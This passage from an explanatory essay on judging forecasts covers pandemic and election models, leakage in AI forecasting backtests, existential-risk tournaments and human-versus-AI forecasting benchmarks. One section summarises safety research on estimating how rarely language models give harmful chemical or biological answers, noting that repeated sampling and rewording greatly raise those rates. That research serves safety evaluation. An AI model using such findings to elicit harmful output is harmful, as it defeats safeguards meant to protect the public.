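The combined projection's 95% intervals contained the outcome about 79% of the time, so misses were roughly four times as common as they should have been. Howerton and colleagues describe this coverage as near its target, which is generous. Individual models' intervals contained the outcome only around 40% of the time. The combined projection also correctly projected growth in only 24% of the periods in which the epidemic was growing, when hospitals most need a warning.

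Grading conditional forecasts only when their condition holds is legitimate, just as an organiser can score the generator's chance of failing only in storms that knock out the grid. Picking the best-matching assumptions afterwards is more doubtful, and Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that it may "tip the scales" against ordinary forecasts, which get one attempt. By the chain rule, if two sets of assumptions are equally likely, a forecaster who has to give a probability for each loses ln 2 = 0.69 in log score per scenario, a penalty the Hub's projections avoid. The selection at least used data on vaccines and variants, not the accuracy of the projections. In 18 of 42 comparisons, however, the chosen weeks and assumptions did not give the best score, so some projections were accurate even though their assumptions matched events less well.

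If the teams also gave a probability for each set of assumptions, and for "none of these", the whole forecast could be scored. Howerton and colleagues suggest another option, which is to rerun the models with the true vaccination rates and variants. This is close to the banks' calculation without trading, but modellers who have seen the epidemic may unintentionally tune their models to it.

The evaluation also has fewer independent observations than its size suggests. The Hub made nearly 1.8 million projections, but they all concern one epidemic in one country, and many rounds cover the same waves. The intervals around the score ratios come from leaving out one week at a time, so they show how much any single week matters, not how the models would do in another pandemic.

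### Elections

A US presidential election has 51 state-level results, but forecast errors in different states are often related. If polls miss the same kind of voter everywhere, a model that relies on them is wrong in many states at once. By the formula above, if the correlation between states' scores is 0.5, the 51 scores carry about as much information as two independent ones.

Grimmer and colleagues estimated how long it would take to rank election models. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, simulated thousands of years of elections from it, and compared its record with those of four rivals. The table shows how many years of elections it takes for the true model to reliably beat each rival at the 95% level.

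| Rival | Brier score on states | Error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 56 | 156 |
| The Cycle | 68 | 2,612 |
| The Economist | 84 | more than 4,000 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 88 | 176 |

These figures are optimistic because the simulation assumes that elections never change. The shorter times in the middle column come from scoring each state alone, which gives an organiser little information about how a model links the states. Those links largely determine a candidate's chance of winning the presidency, so a model can forecast individual states better than another model does and still forecast the winner worse.

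The paper also estimated that a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 96 years to beat a coin-flipping pundit. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who has worked on The Economist's model, thinks the paper overstates its case. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he replies that counting only winners ignores the margin. Forecasters could tell in advance that 1984 and 1996 wouldn't be close, so nobody sensible would have flipped a coin. He also thinks data can eliminate bad models, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016, but he agrees that outcomes can't rank the reasonable ones.

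A simple calculation supports both sides, since margins do reveal bad models sooner but take centuries to separate close rivals. Assume that the national margin is normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 3 points. A forecaster who states this correctly needs about 11 elections (44 years) to lead by two standard errors on the log score against a rival who states 6 points, and about 80 elections (320 years) against a rival who states 4 points.

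Past records are also misleading over short periods. Forecasts based on the economy and the incumbent's record had larger errors than poll-based forecasts in 2008 and 2012 but smaller errors in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average errors were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.9 points of the vote.

### What an AI forecaster may already know

AI systems could in principle backtest on hundreds of periods in an afternoon, but it is hard to restrict them to the information available at the start of each period. A model released in 2026 has no forecasts from 2023, and its training data probably includes what happened afterward. People can't forget outcomes such as the 2024 election result either, but they may have recorded forecasts beforehand.

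A leak does more damage in a joint backtest than on separate questions, because one leaked fact, such as an election result, helps with every question linked to it. Leaks are also harder to detect than gambling. In the coin example, a forecaster who knows the hidden coin scores 12.7 in every scenario, so adding scenarios makes the forecaster's lead look more convincing. Paleka and colleagues identify several ways a forecaster can get leaked information.

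Training data may include events after the model's official cutoff date. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, normally answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. Press reports in October had already discussed a meeting, so the answer may have been a guess. Testing only on events after the model's release date is safe if the developer doesn't update its instructions later, and safer than starting a few months after the stated cutoff. Either limit leaves a short window, which shrinks as cutoffs move closer to release dates. This allows fewer scenarios and only short-range forecasts.

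Search engines also leak later information, even with a date restriction. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only in the pandemic. The pages may well be old, but today's ranking puts them near the top. Some pages are also misdated. One dated January 2024 mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Filtering out pages that mention later events doesn't fix the ranking. Using a simple keyword search, instead of a modern ranking model, on an archive saved at the time is safer but finds less.

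A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. If a backtest run in 2025 includes "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", a forecaster can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Likewise, "Will Sudan have a civil war before 2036?" can already be settled only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and at least 10% in another. To avoid it, a backtest should include a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the test date. In a joint backtest, this has to hold for every cell.

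Questions written from old news articles have a further bias, because newspapers report what happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such data set and gave it no articles to read. The model picked the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, against 25% by chance. On yes/no questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the same method was right 55% and 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

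Writing the questions before the outcomes are known avoids most of these problems. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch used AI agents to write 1,499 questions around the end of September 2025, collect evidence from the web in late October, and resolve the questions in January 2026. Because they saved the evidence, they can give it to newer models and compare them on equal terms. The comparison is fair only for models that didn't learn the outcomes in training, though.

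The number of independent tests is again smaller than the number of questions. The set includes 121 questions on diplomacy in the Gaza war, and if their scores had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about two independent questions. Bosse and colleagues checked for near-duplicates and rated 70% of the sampled pairs within a topic as completely different, but differently worded questions can still depend on the same ceasefire. All the questions also resolved within the same few months.

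Errors in resolving questions matter more for joint forecasts than for forecasts of single events. The automatic resolver was wrong on about 5% of a sample checked by hand. If such errors are independent, a scenario of five events will be assigned to the wrong cell more than a fifth of the time. Errors also give forecasters a reason to avoid small probabilities. Paleka and colleagues analyse a toy case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 5% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round. Forecasters who never go below 9% or above 91% then get a better log score than those who state the true probability. People should therefore check outcomes by hand when a backtest concerns rare cells.

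### Worlds that can be replayed

When there are too few historical cases, researchers can generate more in a simulated world. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's work with Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can replay the game many times from the same saved position, as Lee and colleagues did with their simulated cities, and score a joint forecast against a good estimate of each cell's true probability.

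Researchers can also load a saved game, change one thing, and play on. This lets them tell a conditional forecast from a causal one, which is rarely possible with real outcomes. In the flood example, the generator fails in 50% of the storms in which the grid fails, because floods cause both. Switching off the grid in a simulated storm would leave the generator's chance of failing at 10%. A planner who reads the 50% as causal might pay for a stronger grid connection to protect the generator, when only flood protection would help.

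Replays don't remove the clustering. Replaying one game a thousand times gives very precise probabilities for that starting position, but a forecaster may be good at that position and bad at others. Lee and colleagues' 940 tail questions, for example, came from only 15 cities. If the scores within a city had a correlation of 0.5, the questions would provide no more information than 30 independent ones, however many replays the researchers ran.

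It is also uncertain how far the results apply outside the game. Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts should differ there. That is a reasonable working assumption, but a game has fixed, written rules, while real risks often come from causes that nobody included in the model.

### Rare behaviour of AI models

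AI models offer an unusual chance to test tail forecasts because researchers can ask them a large number of questions. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a small set of requests to forecast the worst case in a large set, then checked the forecast on the large set.

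The method starts with the probability *p* that a request produces a harmful answer, which can be tiny but is rarely zero. It ranks the requests by *p* and fits a straight line through the ten highest values, with −ln(−ln *p*) plotted against the logarithm of how rare each value is. Extending the line forecasts the highest *p* among a larger number of requests. If the riskiest request in a hundred has *p* = 0.1% and the riskiest in a thousand has 1%, −ln *p* falls by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The forecast is 4.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

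In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. The method underestimated the riskiest request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. But both sets of requests came from the same generator, and most of the tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, not of a useful harmful answer.

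Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic requests from real users, scoring each request by the chance that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. The method can fail when the small set lacks a rare kind of request. If one request in 100,000 makes the model misbehave, a test of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including such a request, while a million requests would include about ten. A line fitted to the other requests can't predict that misbehavior, just as data from years of rising house prices couldn't show how mortgages default when prices fall.

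Their solution changes the model instead of the forecaster. They trained models so that the worst cases lie on the line predicted from the small set, and blocked any training step that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In two artificial tests, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic requests, a gentler version typically cut it by a factor of about three.

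Researchers can also measure a rare probability directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, count them, and correct for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a hundredth of one. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in 10,000 samples from the original model, but about five times in 500 from the altered one. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer.

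Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Sampling 10,000 answers to one wording is therefore little help in estimating the risk from other wordings. A developer with a fixed budget learns more by spreading the samples over many wordings.

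## Judging forecasts that rest mainly on priors

Forecasts of the rarest events rest mainly on priors, and organisers have to judge them with few outcomes or none, because nobody can rerun a flood season or a decade of world politics ten thousand times. By contrast, a developer can draw ten thousand answers from a language model to find out how often it gives a harmful one.

### How many outcomes a comparison takes

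Suppose forecaster D's table for the hospital is right, and the organiser wants an 80% chance of finding D significantly ahead of forecaster I at the 5% level. D's lead on the log score for the four cells averages 0.0627 per storm, with a standard deviation of 0.403. Over *n* storms, the standard error of the average lead is 0.403/√*n*. The true lead has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero for significance, plus another 0.84 so that bad luck hides it only one time in five. That gives

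*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.403/0.0627)² ≈ 325.

On the Brier score for "do both fail?", D's lead averages 0.0016 with a standard deviation of 0.0174, and the same formula gives about 930 storms.

Suppose each failure is ten times rarer, at 1%. Forecaster D still gives the generator a 50% chance of failing if the grid fails, so D's probability for the double failure is 0.5%. Forecaster I still treats the failures as independent, so I's probability is 0.01%.

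| What the organiser scores | Storms needed, failures at 10% each | Storms needed, failures at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Log score on the four cells | 325 | 2,040 |
| Log score on "do both fail?" | 600 | 2,780 |
| Brier score on "do both fail?" | 930 | 6,500 |

At ten severe storms a year, 325 storms take 32 years and 2,040 take two centuries. Pooling several hospitals helps only if the same storm doesn't hit more than one of them. If I gave the rarer double failure a probability of 0.1%, keeping D's figure five times I's, the first and last rows would rise to about 3,400 and 9,800. All these numbers are approximate, because most of the evidence comes from a few double failures (about 16 in the 325 storms and 10 in the 2,040). *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the project that identified the superforecasters, says it takes about 100 ordinary questions to tell consistent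 accuracy from lucky guesses.

An organiser who only wants to know whether I's 1% is too low needs fewer storms. In 100 storms, four or more double failures have a probability of 1.8% if I is right and 74% if D is. The larger numbers of storms are for comparing scores, which doesn't require either table to be exactly right. With the rarer failures, even one double failure in 320 storms would be strong evidence against I, who gives a 3% chance of at least one, while D gives 80%. A storm without a double failure does little to distinguish two low forecasts.

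### When the event has never happened

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The table shows three ways to estimate a probability from that 80-year record.

| Method | Calculation | Chance per year | Chance over the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/(80 + 2) | 1.2% | 55% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/(80 + 1) | 0.6% | 33% |
| Rule of three | 3/80 | at most 3.75% | at most 98% |

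Laplace's rule initially treats every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *s* events in *n* years, it gives an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The Jeffreys prior puts more initial weight on probabilities near 0 and 1, and gives (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1). The rule of three gives only an upper limit, which is 3/*n* after *n* years without an event. For 80 quiet years the limit is 3.75%, because a yearly risk that high would produce 80 quiet years in a row about 5% of the time.

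Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the usual formula for adding up risk over time. The chance of at least one event in *T* independent years, each with chance *f*, is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, so 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. A constant 1.2% a year would give 71%, but Laplace's rule gives only 55% because it allows for uncertainty about the true rate. If the first 50 years pass without an event, the rate is probably low, so an event in the next 50 years is less likely too. The unknown rate links the years, just as the unknown coin linked the tosses in the example of the two-headed or two-tailed coin.

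The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting 1945 as a year with an event gives 2/83 under Laplace's rule, or 2.4%, twice the estimate in the table.

A forecaster's choice of prior matters more than anything a living person is likely to observe, because waiting does little to settle whether 0.6% or 1.2% a year is the better figure. Another 80 years without a nuclear attack would have a probability of 61% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher, which would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 1.6. Favouring it by a factor of 20 would take nearly 500 such years. One attack in the next 80 years would favour the higher rate by a factor of only 1.2.

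### Taking the forecast apart

Two forecasters may both say 3% for different reasons. One started from a prior of 1% and tripled the odds (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) because of recent news. The other started from 6% and halved the odds. An organiser who asks for the reference class, the prior and the update separately can see this difference and check each prior against the record of its reference class. *AlphaBet* (2026) gives AI forecasters a similar routine. Under its instructions, they should move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies, and skip any calculation whose inputs they would have to invent, on the grounds that a simulation run on guesses still produces a guess.

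Separating the prior from the update misleads if the forecaster decides on a 3% forecast first and then picks a prior to fit. It also misleads if the same fact is counted twice, for example when the reference class is "tense years" and the forecaster then updates for tension. Having one person set the prior before another reads the news reduces both problems.

The next step is to score the method behind the prior on many similar rare events. If it gave priors for a thousand risks, the organiser can compare their sum with the number of events that occurred, which is the occurrence check from tail calibration. This takes a large set of risks. By the formula above, telling a 1.2% prior from a 0.6% one takes about 8,400 independent years of record if the higher figure is right, such as 105 comparable risks followed for 80 years. Crises cluster, so more years of record are needed in practice.

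Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues come closest to such a test with long-range human forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. They chose topics where between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years. By 2022 they could score the answers. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

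The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have grown, and if a nuclear war had happened, it would have disappeared. With so few events, one more can change which forecasters look skilled. The researchers acknowledge that their samples were small and their probability scale was flawed. Even over many events, a good record on one kind, such as border changes, doesn't validate a prior for a very different kind, such as an engineered pandemic.

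Reporting results under several priors shows whether the choice of prior matters to a decision. Suppose the hospital's records cover 80 storm seasons without a double failure, and protection is worth buying if the risk is above 2%. Starting from Laplace's 1.2%, the planner should buy if other evidence, such as a new flood map, multiplies the odds by at least 1.7. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, the evidence has to multiply them by at least 3.3. If the flood map doubles the odds, the two priors lead to opposite decisions. But the range of results across priors doesn't measure the uncertainty, because all the priors may come from the same unsuitable record, and somebody who adds enough extreme priors can justify any decision.

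The last step is to test forecasters on nearer events that might precede the distant one. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend sets of early-warning indicators, each strongly correlated with the distant outcome but only weakly with the others. They also suggest that forecasters practice in simulated worlds, where they can get feedback on probabilities below 1%.

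Precursor events are a misleading test of forecasts when the forecasters disagree about something else. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director. Its 22 participants included some who put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and others who put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and the researchers looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the groups together, much as they do with conditional trees. The best question they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

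One reason is timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Precursors that resolve by 2030 can't do much to settle a disagreement about when in that period such outcomes will happen.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

This tournament, held from June to October 2022, is the largest attempt to collect such forecasts and test the forecasters on nearer-term questions. Its organisers asked about extinction and about catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war in percentage points, but one commenter on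 the announcement points out that the experts' figure for extinction through nuclear war, 0.55%, is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

Four months of discussion, with money for persuasive arguments, changed few minds. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people look for confirming evidence when they don't expect outcomes to embarrass them. Consistent with this explanation, the participants who worried most about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

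The expert group was not a random sample of experts. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common. People who volunteer for months of discussion about extinction may also differ from colleagues who decline. Still, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit study, treats the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, though it also reports how much the groups disagree.

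On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The groups differed most on AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

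| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The gold medal favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should now give the experts a 79% chance of having it. The ratios for all four results multiply to about 65, but multiplying them assumes that the results are independent, and all four depend on how fast language models improved. If that explains most of the results, the four together provide little more evidence than one.

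It also matters how surprised the superforecasters should have been. If they thought the four results were independent, they gave the combination a chance of about 1 in 32,000. If they thought the results would happen together or not at all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. The published figures are separate probabilities for each result, so we can't tell which is closer to what the superforecasters believed.

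There are two further reasons to discount the surprise. First, people singled out the gold medal after it happened. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave each of 38 independent events a 2.3% chance, at least one would happen 59% of the time. Second, the experts also expected faster technical progress outside AI, where this made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' lead on AI may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change that proved right for AI.

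Accuracy in forecasting a mathematics contest is even weaker evidence of accuracy in forecasting extinction. The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Skill may still matter, because 38 questions measure an individual's skill poorly and noisy measurement pushes correlations towards zero. But the result means neither group can use its near-term record to defend its figure for 2100.

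### Scoring forecasters on each other's forecasts

The tournament also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had proposed this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that will never resolve, or not for decades. The organiser divides accurate forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median, so forecasters get feedback within days.

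Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three match. Any of these answers is stable, because once all three give it, nobody gains by switching alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, only 500 million can win the prize.

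Their first study tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. In it, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. On a standardised measure where lower is better, the median was −0.52 for people rewarded for matching superforecasters and −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, a difference that isn't significant (p = 0.40). People with neither incentive scored −0.34. On full distributions, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy, −0.51 against −0.61 (p = 0.03). That result matters more for risk assessment, which depends on the tails. All ten questions concerned the next few weeks, where good data existed.

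In the second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of the death toll were still much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasters who read the same sources can agree closely and share an error. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

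Reciprocal scoring has a particular weakness when the forecast rests on a prior. Karger and colleagues' model assumes that forecasters start with no shared prior, in which case each does best by reporting their own evidence. Suppose instead that everybody knows the same base rate, and that a forecaster's best estimate of the truth moves a share *w* of the way from the base rate to what their own research suggests. Let *a* be the weight that they put on the truth, and 1 − *a* the weight on matching the others. If everyone behaves in the same way, the best report moves only a share

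*aw*/(1 − (1 − *a*)*w*)

of the way. With *w* and *a* both at one half, that is a third instead of a half. With *a* at zero, the best report is the base rate itself, because each forecaster expects the others' research to be less striking than their own, and expects them to reason the same way. The method therefore suppresses the private evidence that an organiser most wants when outcomes can't supply any.

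For the same reason, one of the tournament's findings is hard to interpret. Participants who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so in a group where most estimates are low, those with low estimates will usually predict the group well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, but this is little evidence of whether their own forecasts were wrong.

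Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, and trusting reciprocal scores only where they also predict real outcomes. This condition is sensible, but so far researchers have checked it only on short-range questions.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, thinks it is a mistake to ask for the probability of an extreme event. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called superforecasting a "masquerade" when people use it to assess tails. Tetlock and his co-authors objected that the word suggests fraud.

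Taleb (2019) makes the formal argument in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. A planner who treats a disaster as a yes/no event multiplies the probability of passing a threshold *K* by the loss at *K*. The true expected loss from passing the threshold is larger because losses can exceed *K*. For a normal distribution, the ratio of the true figure to the planner's tends to 1 as *K* rises. For a distribution whose tail falls like *K* to the power −α, the ratio tends to α/(α − 1) as *K* rises, which is 2 for α = 2 and 7.7 for α = 1.15. For α of 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

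Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people in the next decade. The first uses α = 2 and the second α = 0.5, with deaths limited to eight billion.

| | α = 2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million deaths | 10% | 10% |
| More than 10 million | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| More than 100 million | 0.001% | 1% |
| Expected deaths from such pandemics | 0.2 million | 18 million |

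No score on the first row can distinguish between the forecasters, although their expected death tolls differ by a factor of about 90. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo put α for pandemics below 1 and say that averages of past events are a poor guide when tails are so heavy. With α of about 1.13, an average would need around 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution.

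Tetlock and colleagues replied that their tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve soon, not to describe tails. Better answers to those questions, they argued, could give early warning of larger dangers. They illustrate the gain with hypothetical curves based on tournament results. To catch 84% of the events that matter, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 50% of the other cases, and ordinary forecasters in 67%.

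They also argue that Taleb's precautionary advice depends on probabilities that he doesn't state. Anybody can tell a frightening story about genetically modified crops or a particle collider, and no government can guard against every such danger. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo limit their advice to systemic risks that multiply, as infections do. That leaves fewer risks, but a government still has to set priorities among them.

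In 2023 Taleb and colleagues rejected the idea that the two programmes complement each other. They also disagree with Tetlock about whether he and Taleb had called the programmes complementary in a 2013 paper. Their new result is that a small error in a probability can mean a huge error in the size of the loss. If the tail follows a power law, the loss that has a given probability is proportional to that probability to the power −1/α. Halving the probability therefore raises the corresponding loss by 41% for α = 2 but quadruples it for α = 0.5.

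They also asked whether refining the estimate of a South China Sea conflict from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent president would have done differently after raising the estimated chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10%. Both examples are fair. Moving from 15% to 17% matters only to someone whose threshold for acting lies between the two, and is then worth at most 2% of the loss. In the hospital's case, moving from I's 1% to D's 5% crosses the 2% threshold and is worth 3 million.

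Taleb is right about single thresholds, but organisers can fix most of the problem by asking for the probabilities of passing 1 million, 10 million and 100 million deaths. Comparing the answers reveals the α that the forecaster has in mind. Research on combining experts also supports asking for more than a single number. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts have such fat tails that averaging more experts can make the result worse, while adding experts who give probability distributions helps.

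We still don't know whether anyone, superforecaster or statistician, can forecast the higher thresholds accurately. Tournaments have hardly tested this, and the alternative, extreme value theory, estimates α from past disasters, so it also relies on a prior from a reference class. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo themselves warn that past intervals between pandemics are an inadequate guide to current risk, because global travel makes extreme outbreaks more likely. An organiser should therefore treat an estimated α like any other prior, and ask which pandemics were used to estimate it and how the expected death toll changes under other values.

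## Comparing human and AI forecasters on joint questions

Most comparisons of human and AI forecasters use separate yes/no questions, on which the two now perform about equally well. There is much less evidence on joint questions, and most of it concerns older models or lacks a real human baseline.

### Where separate questions stand

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which no AI system had done before. AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May on questions generated from data series, such as share prices.

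The test measured how compatible the data were with equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. The data are also compatible with a modest human lead, and the Institute describes the result as closer to parity than to an AI lead.

The human forecasts date from July 2024, and today's systems answer different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the benchmark adjusts for this by penalizing a bad score less on a hard question than on an easy one. It uses the market's own Brier score to measure the difficulty of market questions, and a statistical model to estimate both question difficulty and forecaster skill for data-series questions. The method depends on forecasters sharing some questions. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared none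 with the superforecasters, so comparing them relied on other models that linked the two through shared questions. The Institute acknowledges that this extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the baseline is old. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although Good Judgment's research found that teams do better. The second objection is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let the 39 superforecasters see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise. But each question got only about eight forecasts on average, while Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 people, so the benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do at their best.

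Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems mostly collect market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that when the prompt contained the market price, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it, and 26 of the 122 forecasts matched it exactly. Copying prices would be much less useful on joint questions, because many single events have a market price but few pairs of events have one for every combination of outcomes.

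Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the summer result is compatible with a lead of up to about six points for either side, but not with the professionals' leads of 8.9 to 20.0 points in 2024 and 2025.

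Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup, in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

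### ForecastBench's combination questions

AI systems had to make joint forecasts for ForecastBench's original question pairs. Karger and colleagues drew 250 pairs from markets and 250 from data series. Each market pair required four probabilities, one for each combination of outcomes. Each data-series pair required 32, because the systems had to forecast all four combinations at eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

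The table shows the 2024 results as average Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Standard questions only | With combination questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| General public | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Best AI model | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.130 (GPT-4o) |

The superforecasters' lead over the best model doubled, from 0.026 to 0.054, and Karger and colleagues concluded that the models were significantly worse at combination questions. But the human surveys contained no pairs, so the researchers calculated the human joint forecasts by multiplying each group's separate forecasts, as forecaster I does for the hospital. They argue that this understates human accuracy, since people could have allowed for links between events. That is true of people who judge links well, but people who state joint probabilities directly often make them too high, as in the Linda and Istanbul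 experiments, so real answers could have scored worse than the products.

The fall in the superforecasters' score from 0.096 to 0.076 doesn't mean that they are better at pairs, because an uninformed forecast also scores lower on cells than on a single question. Exactly one of a pair's four cells happens, so giving each cell 25% scores an average of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4 = 0.19, while giving a single question 50% scores 0.25.

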